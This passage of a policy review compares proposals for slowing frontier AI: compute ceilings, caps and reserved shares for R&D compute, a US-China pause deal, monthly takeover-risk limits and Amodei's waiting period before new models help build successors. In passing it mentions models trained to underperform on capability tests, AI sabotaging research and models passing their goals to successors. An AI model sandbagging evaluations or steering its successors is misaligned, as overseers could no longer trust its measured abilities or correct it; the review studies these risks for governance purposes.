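| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP: only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 operations a second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 operations a second: licence |
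| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 operations a second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 operations a second: licence |
| Trager and colleagues | – | 10^24 FLOP: regulation |
| PauseAI | – | 10^25 FLOP: evaluations decide whether work continues |
| Scholefield and colleagues, conditional treaty | Case by case, if auditors find unacceptable risk | A compute threshold: audits |

A dash means the two reviews list no number. The same number can have very different consequences. At 10^25 FLOP, a developer would break the law under Al Ramiah's plan but would need only a licence under *A Narrow Path*. The EU's AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers at that level but lets them continue.

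The outright bans differ by a factor of 1,000, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Miotti has proposed limits at both ends of this range, and *A Narrow Path* would license much of what his 2023 treaty would have banned. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would, unless it was lowered, allow models in a little over six years as capable as those that take 10^27 FLOP to train today. Two plans from 2026 would deliberately raise their caps over time, though more slowly than compute would grow without them.

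*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit processing speed. In theory, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10^19 operations a second, and 100,000 can perform about 10^20. Hardware at the lower limit would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^27 operations. If that limit applies to the cluster used for training, it would stop most developers long before they reached the ceiling on total compute.

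### Low thresholds and harmless work

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would ban training models that already seem safe enough for public use. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using these models, and that the ceiling has to leave room for better methods. If training methods became three times as efficient in a year, a developer could then match DeepSeek-V3's run without breaking the limit. This supports their case for a margin, but it also means the margin would disappear quickly if the research ban failed.

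MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly but, like the Future of Life Institute in 2023, uses compute as a proxy. It sets the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and it thinks banning some harmless models would do little harm compared with permitting one that escapes control. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have.

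The monitored band is harder to defend on these grounds. MIRI says that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless. Such a run costs only $10,000 to $20,000 at the rental prices Epoch AI assumed for 2024. The small model the European Commission used as an example in its guidelines took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so training it under the treaty would have required American and Chinese inspectors on site. Hobbyists would seldom be affected, but MIRI notes that 16 H100s are about what a well-funded university laboratory has.

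Scher and colleagues answer that overseeing mid-sized runs would show the technical body how fast methods were improving, which it needs to know to adjust the ceiling. That is a good reason to collect reports on such runs, but a weaker one for making each run wait for two governments. The technical body could also exempt safe uses, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, or presume approval for them. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has a lighter rule for the same band, under which the developer may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes.

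## Two 2026 plans to ration compute: rising caps and reserved shares

MIRI's draft treaty relies on a research ban to keep better methods from making its ceiling less effective. Two plans from the summer of 2026 would let research continue but give it less compute. In June, felipecalerof proposed limits on the compute each company may use for R&D and for any single training run. Regulators could raise these limits over time. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed that frontier companies in the United States reserve most of their compute for customers and for published safety research.

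### A cap on research as well as training

The main limit in felipecalerof's plan is a hard cap on the total compute a company may put into R&D in a year. By limiting experiments, it would slow the efficiency gains that wear down a limit on training runs alone. But it would take a while to work. A company that runs fewer experiments this year can still train its next model with the methods it already has, and it could pour its whole allowance into one enormous run. He therefore adds a backstop, a cap on the size of any single run, which limits what companies can gain from scale in the meantime. (He would also tax R&D compute below the hard cap.)

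The backstop would also make it harder for a company to report research as inference, because a single job that occupies tens of thousands of connected chips for months would be hard to disguise.

Regulators would add up all the operations a company performs for R&D, including failed runs. felipecalerof prefers this to counting money or chip-hours, which he thinks companies could game more easily. For borderline cases, he asks whether the company controls the compute and whether the output benefits its R&D. Generating synthetic training data would therefore count, but running a model that only helps the finance department would not. The European Commission lets developers leave exploratory research out of their totals, but under this plan it would be a large part of the count.

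A company could earn a higher R&D cap by getting a safety case approved. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company can manage faster progress. This would give companies a commercial reason to invest in safety research. One reason felipecalerof favours general limits is that experts disagree about what would make a system safe enough to train or release, and whoever approves the safety cases would still have to settle much the same question.

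He acknowledges two gaps in limits on individual companies. Companies learn from published research and from one another, so the whole field might keep improving even if each company did less. Regulators might then need a cap for the field as well. A company cap also restricts only the leaders, so smaller developers could catch up, which would increase the danger if it depends on how many companies have a powerful model.

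felipecalerof does not settle on a number for either cap. One that was too high would change nothing until companies reached it, so someone would have to keep adjusting the caps. He worries that a central body would be too slow to do this. One remedy is a schedule, based on a forecast of progress, that applies unless officials override it. Another is a circuit breaker that tightens the caps automatically, for example when a company devotes more than a certain share of its compute to running AI systems on its own research.

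### How a rising cap differs from a fixed ceiling

The effect of a cap depends on how fast it rises compared with how fast compute would have grown without it. Suppose that without a limit, the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, then grows 15-fold a year. If a cap lets the largest run double each year, effective compute grows sixfold a year, and under a fixed ceiling it still grows threefold.

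To compare these rates, it makes sense to use logarithms, which treat each doubling of effective compute as an equal step:

pace = log(yearly growth under the limit) ÷ log(yearly growth without it)

This gives log 6 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.66 for the rising cap and log 3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.41 for the fixed ceiling.

| | Largest run grows | Effective compute grows | Pace | Time to make two years' normal progress |
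|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5× a year | 15× a year | 100% | 2 years |
| Cap that doubles yearly | 2× a year | 6× a year | 66% | 3 years |
| Fixed ceiling | Not at all | 3× a year | 41% | 4.9 years |

The fixed ceiling gains more time but builds up a larger overhang. After three years without limits, the largest run would use 125 times as much compute as at the start. Under the rising cap it would use eight times as much, so if the cap suddenly ended and companies had the chips, they could scale up by a factor of about 16. Under the fixed ceiling the factor would be 125. The first jump is worth about a year of normal progress and the second about 21 months. Each equals the delay that the limit had caused, so a sudden end could undo the whole delay.

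Weaker demand for chips would make the real jump smaller. felipecalerof also suggests avoiding the jump by continuing to raise the training cap slowly until technical limits, such as delays in sending data between chips, make larger runs impractical even without a cap.

Regulators could choose other rates. To halve the pace in this example, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of √15 ≈ 3.9 a year, so the cap could rise by only 29% a year. To cut the pace to a third, the cap would have to fall by 18% a year, because better methods alone would exceed that pace. If the aim is a deep slowdown, this is a strong reason to limit experiments too.

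For simplicity, the example assumes that efficiency triples each year regardless of the limits. The R&D cap is meant to keep efficiency from growing that fast, and the training cap would also prevent some discoveries that need large runs. If efficiency only doubled each year, the pace would fall to 51% under the rising cap and 26% under the fixed ceiling. It is uncertain how strongly efficiency depends on experimental compute, so a regulator would have to set the caps, measure the results and adjust.

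### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project would ration compute by percentage. In its example, a frontier company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. The company could keep selling access to its existing models, so it would lose less money than if its chips stood idle.

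The group recommends phasing this in. The US government could begin with a customer share of 100%, which would take little preparation. A company would then have no compute for training and would have to switch off any chips its customers did not need. This would stop pretraining, reinforcement learning and internal use, whereas Anthropic's delay in November affected only pretraining. It would also stop safety experiments, and exempting them would require someone to distinguish them from capabilities research. The group therefore sees the 100% rule as a stopgap until a system that allows some training is ready.

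Even a complete halt has loopholes. A company could generate and store large amounts of training data before the halt. During the halt, its engineers could also keep finding ways to run models more cheaply, which would make the company more efficient once the halt ended.

With a share below 100%, companies could disguise research as serving customers. A company could sell compute to an outside firm that used the company's models to write training data, or to generate and grade answers for reinforcement learning. The company could then buy the results, and the records would show that the compute had served a customer. It could also train on its records of customers' requests and the models' replies. To prevent both, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or to train on customer data or other records from external inference.

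Auditors would have to check where a company's training data came from as well as what its chips were doing. The group wants them to work inside the company, with access like that of a trusted employee. They could come from a government agency or an independent firm. If penalties were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice, but the group would still prefer auditors on site.

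Percentages remove one weakness of felipecalerof's caps, because a company gains nothing by splitting into smaller ones if each must reserve the same shares. But a percentage still lets R&D grow along with the company. Suppose a company now spends 66% of its compute on capabilities R&D and the rule cuts this to 5%, about a thirteenth as much. If its total compute triples each year, the 5% will equal the old amount after about two years and four months. Regulators would have to raise the minimum shares to maintain the slowdown.

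The AI Futures Project expects them to do so, using measurements of what the best models can do. It suggests a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, with some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. A company might train a model to underperform to avoid stricter limits. Auditors could look for this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which might bring out its hidden ability, and by using AI systems to search the company's research for signs of such training.

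*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the source of the 66% figure, proposes a newer and milder version of the idea. In its example, capabilities R&D falls from 66% to 20% of compute, and customers get 51%. Each company would log every job in a database, including how many chip-hours it took. Dean and Larsen argue that basic logs would not stop a company determined to cheat, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of the company's total compute, a company allowed 20% could use 26%, which regulators might accept, but one allowed 5% could use 11%, more than twice its limit. Very low shares may therefore be hard to enforce even with good audits.

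Fist, Khan and colleagues make a similar proposal in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, though they are less sure that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the costs. Governments would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once the research crossed that threshold, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues think governments should prepare for this now because it would otherwise be impossible to carry out.

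### Why companies would have to publish their safety research

A minimum for safety research gives companies a reason to label other work as safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find this very hard to catch, because companies know far more about their own research than the regulator does and because most projects will probably improve both safety and capabilities. For example, research on making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful.

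The group would solve this by making companies publish what they do with the 25%. If a company used that compute to make its models more capable, it would pay for the work and its competitors would get the results for free. Auditors could then focus on whether the company had published everything, which is easier to check than what the research was for. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to nonprofits that work on AI safety.

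Too much openness could make the research less useful. Safety researchers learn most about a frontier model by working with its code and training methods, but a company will not want to use these in an experiment if it has to reveal them. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that companies would do little harm by spending all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish all results, and all code apart from agreed exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more, but the auditors would make sure any advance in capabilities was disclosed. Once the system seemed to work, the government would raise the minimum to something like 25%.

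Publishing an advance removes a company's private advantage but lets competitors use it, including those in China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months in raw capabilities, and that much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods discovered in the United States. A slowdown in the United States would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. Publishing research would partly offset this effect, so the group limits its domestic publication rule to safety research.

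It allows for such leakage in its estimate of how the rule would affect progress. The group used its forecasting model to test the effect of the government imposing the 70% and 25% minimums when AI could fully automate software engineering. It assumed that capabilities insights from the safety research would be worth another 5% of compute, on top of the 5% companies could openly spend. The rule would then have the same effect as reserving 90% for customers and letting companies use the other 10% as they liked.

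In the model, most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability. The group would prefer more of it to come late in the process, when it thinks the risks of going too fast are greatest and AI systems will be able to help more with safety research. This is close to felipecalerof's idea of a critical window. The group suggests that regulators start with a lenient limit and tighten it as models approach dangerous capabilities, although regulators would have to recognise the danger in time. The result also depends on the model's parameters, which the group takes from the median estimates of two of its members.

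### Plan A: the same idea between two rivals

The AI Futures Project hopes that domestic limits would lead to international ones. In July 2026, a month before the domestic proposal, it published Plan A, a recommended agreement between the United States and China, as a story about the next 14 years. In the story, *AI 2040*, the two countries make a deal in 2029, open all AI research to the public and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the project's announcement of *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action. The six authors, among them the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do intend the consequences in the story as predictions of what would happen if governments did.

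Plan A starts with a pause. According to the blog post *Executive summary*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and new training runs stop worldwide while governments negotiate the rules for resuming. The pause would last a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

People could keep using AI during this time if engineers converted data centres to run only inference. The domestic version of this rule relies on auditors, but two rival governments would want technical proof. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes checks meant to establish that chips do nothing but run permitted models. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the calculations and see whether the results matched. Operators could also supply zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without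 revealing the data behind it. Both methods need additional measures to account for any computing the operator did not declare.

Plan A starts with these inference checks and adds checks on training later. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into the inference checks. Checks on training are arguably harder to build, because they have to show, for example, that a run stayed below an agreed number of operations. But they would allow some training to continue. If only the inference checks existed when the pause was due to end, the two countries could either stay paused or resume training without proof of what the other was doing.

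Neither kind of tool is ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The AI Futures Project also thinks that, without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. Its *Plan A* follow-up on further work reports that some preparation for inference-only conversion is under way but more remains to be done. These tools would make a pause much less disruptive, so developing them could make governments more willing to agree to one.

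Once training resumed, Plan A would require every frontier company to publish its algorithms and give others access to its models. MIRI, by contrast, would make it illegal to publish better training methods. The AI Futures Project expects openness to help safety researchers, let countries check whether others are following the rules, and discourage companies from paying for advances that their rivals can copy. It wants dozens of companies in several countries to catch up with the leaders, so that none gains overwhelming power.

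But openness also lets anyone with a hidden cluster of chips use the best methods, so the plan depends on knowing where the chips are. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and data centres that train AI would add basic information to a public database, such as the size of their training runs.

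Critics have compared this to a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten finds the comparison overblown because the United States already tracks medicines such as Xanax similarly, from the factory to the customer. It guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The analogy with medicines works well for factories and large data centres, but less well for checks on what the chips are doing, because pharmacists don't have to prove how customers use their pills.

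The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes open AI science but objects that the deal has no procedures for making decisions. A more sympathetic post, *total research transparency would be nice*, treats openness as the main way the countries would work out their rules. Shared information would help them negotiate, but it would not settle what happens when both have read the same research and disagree about whether the next training run is safe.

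### The threat to destroy compute

A long deal would build up a stock of spare chips, which the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder". Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, the countries would race much faster and more dangerously than if they had never made a deal.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If uncontrolled AI development were 99% likely to end in human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But suppose the risk without a deal is 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented AI systems from improving themselves very quickly. A failed deal could then cause that rapid takeoff. Plan A therefore makes more sense for people who are very pessimistic about a world without a deal, or who think the deal would hold.

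The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could disable the other's new computing capacity if the deal broke down. Astral Codex Ten describes cryptographic software on the chips that would eventually let either China or the United States stop the chips from working at any time. Each country could also build data centres where the other could physically destroy them. Neither government would then gain much by breaking the agreement, because it would lose the chips it needed to exploit its head start.

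This would reduce one part of the overhang, the stock of chips. The countries would still have the methods that companies had published over the years, which they could use to get more out of the surviving hardware. The threat also has to work when relations are at their worst, when each side has the strongest reason to disable its own switches or strike first. A country with a secret stock of chips might even welcome mutual destruction, since its rival would lose more.

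The domestic plan depends less on such a threat. The AI Futures Project expects it to gain about a year, compared with years or even decades for an international deal, so fewer chips would accumulate. The American government could also loosen the limits without anyone else's consent if China was about to take the lead. Semafor admires Plan A's economic optimism but likens its politics to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside self-interest and greed.

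### Limiting the risk directly

All these plans limit compute because regulators can measure it. The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit risk itself. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the probability that a company's work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, and a company above the limit would have to reduce its risk before continuing. The project also suggests that, instead of reserving shares of compute, the government could let companies use only older models for AI research.

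Such a rule would let companies choose how to become safer. They could use an AI design that needed ten times as much compute but was easier to monitor, spend more on monitoring the models they use internally, or withdraw a model that had tried to pass its own goals on to its successor. A rule about compute shares rewards none of these steps. A company with a strong safety case could also move faster, which would give researchers more time to work with models capable enough to help them.

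As an example, the group suggests a limit of about 1% a month for each company. It supposes that at full speed, AI would take 18 months to get from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of takeover. Regulation might reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a constant and independent risk of 1% a month for 18 months, the total is

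1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%.

But the 18-month figure assumes no slowdown. If the rule added a year, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 1 − 0.99^(3 × 30) ≈ 60%. To keep the total at 40%, regulators would have to lower the monthly limit to just under 0.6%. A monthly limit therefore needs a limit on total risk as well, because otherwise a slower, more careful route could permit more risk than a fast one.

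The AI Futures Project admits that its threshold is "enormously high". It cites American aviation rules for comparison, which allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. The group defends the number as the best the United States might manage alone. A deal with China could allow a much lower threshold, because American companies would no longer have to stay ahead of unregulated rivals.

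More fundamentally, nobody can check the estimates against experience, as aviation regulators can by studying accidents, because an irreversible takeover could happen only once. METR has assessed risks at frontier companies, but its report gave no numerical probabilities, so the assessors would have to develop their methods as they worked. Two competent teams could easily arrive at 0.5% and 5% for the same company, and the average would depend on which teams the government had chosen.

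The group lists other weaknesses. Companies would press assessors to find their systems safe. They might neglect research that takes years to produce results, since a monthly limit rewards whatever lowers the risk now. Assessors who looked at one company at a time could overlook the danger of a competitor stealing that company's model.

A government could also abuse a limit on risk. If an assessor puts a company's risk at 3% when the limit is 1%, the evidence is mostly the assessor's judgment, which a government that wanted to punish the company could influence without leaving any proof. A limit on compute is easier to verify, because an auditor would have records to prove that a company devoted 40% of its compute to capabilities research when the limit was 5%. The AI Futures Project still considers a well-run limit on risk the best of its options, but would give the country time to prepare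 before relying on one.

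## Amodei's waiting period and other limits on AI that builds AI

The rationing plans would slow AI research by giving it less compute, while another approach restricts which AI systems may help with the research. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. On 30 November he proposed a law that would stop companies from immediately using a newly trained model to help develop its successor. He also said Anthropic would try a short version of the rule itself.

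### How a new model speeds up work on the next one

Once a developer finishes training a model, its engineers can use it in their research to write training code, filter data, speed up calculations on the chips or analyse experiments. If the new model does this better than the old one, the developer finds improvements and trains the successor sooner.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. More code does not necessarily mean better models, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled is a better guide. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted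 the analysis of bottlenecks.

A waiting period delays a company's use of a newly finished model for research. The company may still train other models, sell the new one to customers and continue its research with the old one.

### The proposed law and Anthropic's trial

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI for years to speed up calculations and write data-filtering code, which he considers unremarkable. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon become capable of this, and that no company should do it.

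Amodei proposes separating the two with a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the loop from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

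Amodei wants a federal law to include five principles: the waiting period, risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside experts with employee-like access), and pacing the frontier more broadly. The waiting period would depend on the evaluators, because nobody outside the company could otherwise see what its staff use a model for.

Anthropic's own wait is much shorter. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on upcoming models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Safety work is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic may lengthen the wait and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting on the next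 generation.

### How much time a wait would gain

In his September essay, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make systems safer. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

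Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress could accelerate. elifland (Lifland's username), bhalstead and colleagues (2025) introduced an earlier version in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The model forecasts when AI will fully automate coding, then take over "research taste" (the skill of choosing which experiments to run), and eventually reach superintelligence, defined as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

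The delay is small because research continues with the best model that has already completed its wait, and this model is only slightly behind the newest one. A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that the old model makes research s_old times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it s_new times as fast. During a wait of w days, the company does an amount of research that would have taken w × s_old ÷ s_new days with the new model. The wait therefore costs it

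days lost = w × (1 − s_old ÷ s_new).

| Research speed with old model | Research speed with new model | Days lost to a 60-day wait | Days lost to a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 2× | 6 | 1.4 |
| 3× | 4× | 15 | 3.5 |
| 2× | 4× | 30 | 7 |
| Research stops during the wait | Any | 60 | 14 |

These losses add up over generations. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait loses 30 days of progress per generation, so it takes about four generations to lose 126 days. The loss grows if models start to arrive less than 60 days apart, because researchers are then two or more generations behind. This is one reason a wait has more effect when progress is very fast.

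Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, also estimated the effect for earlier milestones.

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock. Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. He calls this generous because a real law might cover only large improvements. The two sets of results are consistent, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other.

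The same modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other R&D continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, a two-week wait for every new model would probably gain more time than a six-week delay to one training run.

Some critics doubt the forecasts behind these estimates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability also grew much more slowly from June to October than the AI Futures Project predicted in its original scenario. If AI speeds up research less than assumed in the model, s_old and s_new are closer together and a wait gains even less time. But a wait would also be less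 necessary, because AI would improve more slowly and people would have more time to react.

### Letting researchers use only older models

The AI Futures Project had proposed a stricter version of the rule in August. Companies could use a model for AI research only after a set number of months had passed since it finished training. The group's best guess was nine months, which is three to four and a half times Amodei's initial wait.

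To see how much difference the longer period makes, suppose that AI's boost to research doubles every d months and that the newest permitted model is a months old. Research then runs at

2^(−a ÷ d)

of the speed it would have with the newest model.

| AI's boost to research doubles every | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 99% | 94% | 92% | 77% |
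| 6 months | 95% | 80% | 71% | 35% |
| 3 months | 90% | 63% | 50% | 13% |

This is only the immediate effect, because slower research would also lengthen the doubling time, making the old models less of a handicap. But the rule would still have much more effect when AI is improving quickly. The AI Futures Project thinks this could make it acceptable to people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast, since they would expect the rule to have little effect.

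In the group's own modelling, a nine-month rule allows faster progress than reserved compute shares while AI is less capable and slower progress once it is more capable. More of the extra time therefore comes when AI is closer to being dangerous, as the group wants. The rule would also delay when AI systems could sabotage research or train their successors to share their goals. The public would usually get a model before the company's own AI researchers could use it, which would give outsiders time to discover its abilities and faults.

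A longer waiting period creates a larger overhang. If a government lifted a nine-month waiting period, researchers could immediately switch to models nine months newer. If it lifted Amodei's, they could switch to models two or three months newer.

The most extreme version would ban any use of AI in AI research. The group lists this as an option but considers an age limit more sustainable for a country acting alone.

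### Limits set by capability

With an age limit, researchers can eventually use any model, however powerful. The AI Futures Project also suggests a capability limit, which would allow researchers to use only models below a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It thinks the United States, acting alone, could keep such a limit constant only if the permitted score were fairly high.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To find the perplexity, one takes the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that did come next:

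perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1 ÷ N)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

A minimum perplexity has an advantage over MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP because it does not weaken as training methods become more efficient. A model trained with a better method reaches the minimum with less compute. Perplexity also falls fairly predictably as developers increase pretraining compute, so they could estimate before a run whether a model would fall below the minimum. This is hard to do for most other measures of capability.

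Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, so it would miss much recent progress. Reinforcement learning, or letting a model compute for longer before it answers, can make it far better at programming or research without improving those predictions. A rule would need to combine perplexity with tests of what models can do. The companies would also have to agree on a secret set of test texts and a way to compare models that divide text into different tokens. They would need safeguards against cheating, because a company could raise its model's perplexity by making the model report less confident probabilities.

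OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a limit, which could change over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. That measure is closer to what people worry about than perplexity is, since the danger comes from systems that humans can no longer understand or control.

A limit on how far AI may surpass humans would be much harder to write into law. AI systems are far ahead of most people at some tasks and behind at others, so an average score could hide a dangerous skill at hacking. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to compare AI with an average person, the best expert or a whole research team. The margin also gets harder to measure as it grows, because human examiners eventually struggle to write questions or check the answers. Someone would also have to decide when to widen the margin, and AI companies would have a commercial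 interest in widening it quickly.

A limit like this could stop progress at a certain level, while a waiting period only slows the next step. Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security have kept up, and he prefers this to caps on R&D compute. Lifland disagrees, and thinks that given the current science of risk assessment, regulators would have to make contested judgments about which models to block.

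### Objections to the waiting period

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the wait is far too short. Lifland calls it a good first step but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. The United States could not slow down for that long alone, in his view, without losing its lead over China. He wants a pause in AI R&D as soon as possible while the two countries negotiate. If the negotiations fail, he wants American companies to resume as slowly as they can without falling behind.

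Amodei responds to the charge that 60 to 90 days is too short by saying that this is only the starting point and that the agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland also sees value in Anthropic's trial as practice for a longer rule. But the lead over China limits how much an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei writes in his September essay, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He thinks American companies are seldom more than six to 12 months ahead. A delay of 126 days, or about four months, might fit within that lead, but even one year of the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September would use up all of it. On his own figures, he would need the agreement with China that he set out as the third step of his September plan to gain that much time. Lifland complains that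 there is little about this in the November essay.

Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, doubts that the United States would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead it would need, nobody had a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

Other critics think the plan would help the companies it is meant to restrain. The investor David Sacks calls it regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, similarly argues that only the largest companies can afford the lawyers to deal with such rules, so they would write the rules themselves and keep newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei discusses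 at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it.

The objection that regulation can favour established companies is stronger against the rest of Amodei's plan than against the waiting period. A newcomer whose models are behind the frontier would not have to wait, and one that reached the frontier would wait as long as everyone else. A fixed period also leaves officials little to decide, though they would have more discretion over when to extend it and which models to block. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgments. That would help, but a lawful process can still favour established companies if they supply most of the expertise.

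A more immediate weakness of a voluntary wait is that competitors don't have to follow it. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google's Logan Kilpatrick spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the company. If Anthropic waits alone, it loses ground to Google, and the frontier may hardly slow. This is a good reason to require the wait by law.

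### What counts as a new model, and as capabilities research

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training and keep improving it after they first deploy it, so models do not come in distinct generations. If a law required a waiting period only for models that scored at least 10% higher than the one before, a company could make ten successive improvements of 9% each and more than double its model's score without waiting.

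annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way to close this gap. Regulators would compare each checkpoint with the last model that had completed its wait, so small improvements would add up. Once any checkpoint was substantially more capable, the whole model family would be covered. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, and models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt.

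To start the waiting period, the developer would send an auditor a hash of the checkpoint, a short code calculated from its exact parameters. Changing the parameters would change the hash, so the developer could not submit an early version and use a better one when the wait ended. The developer could keep training during the wait. annawang decided against banning this because a ban would lead developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better methods would accumulate while training was paused.

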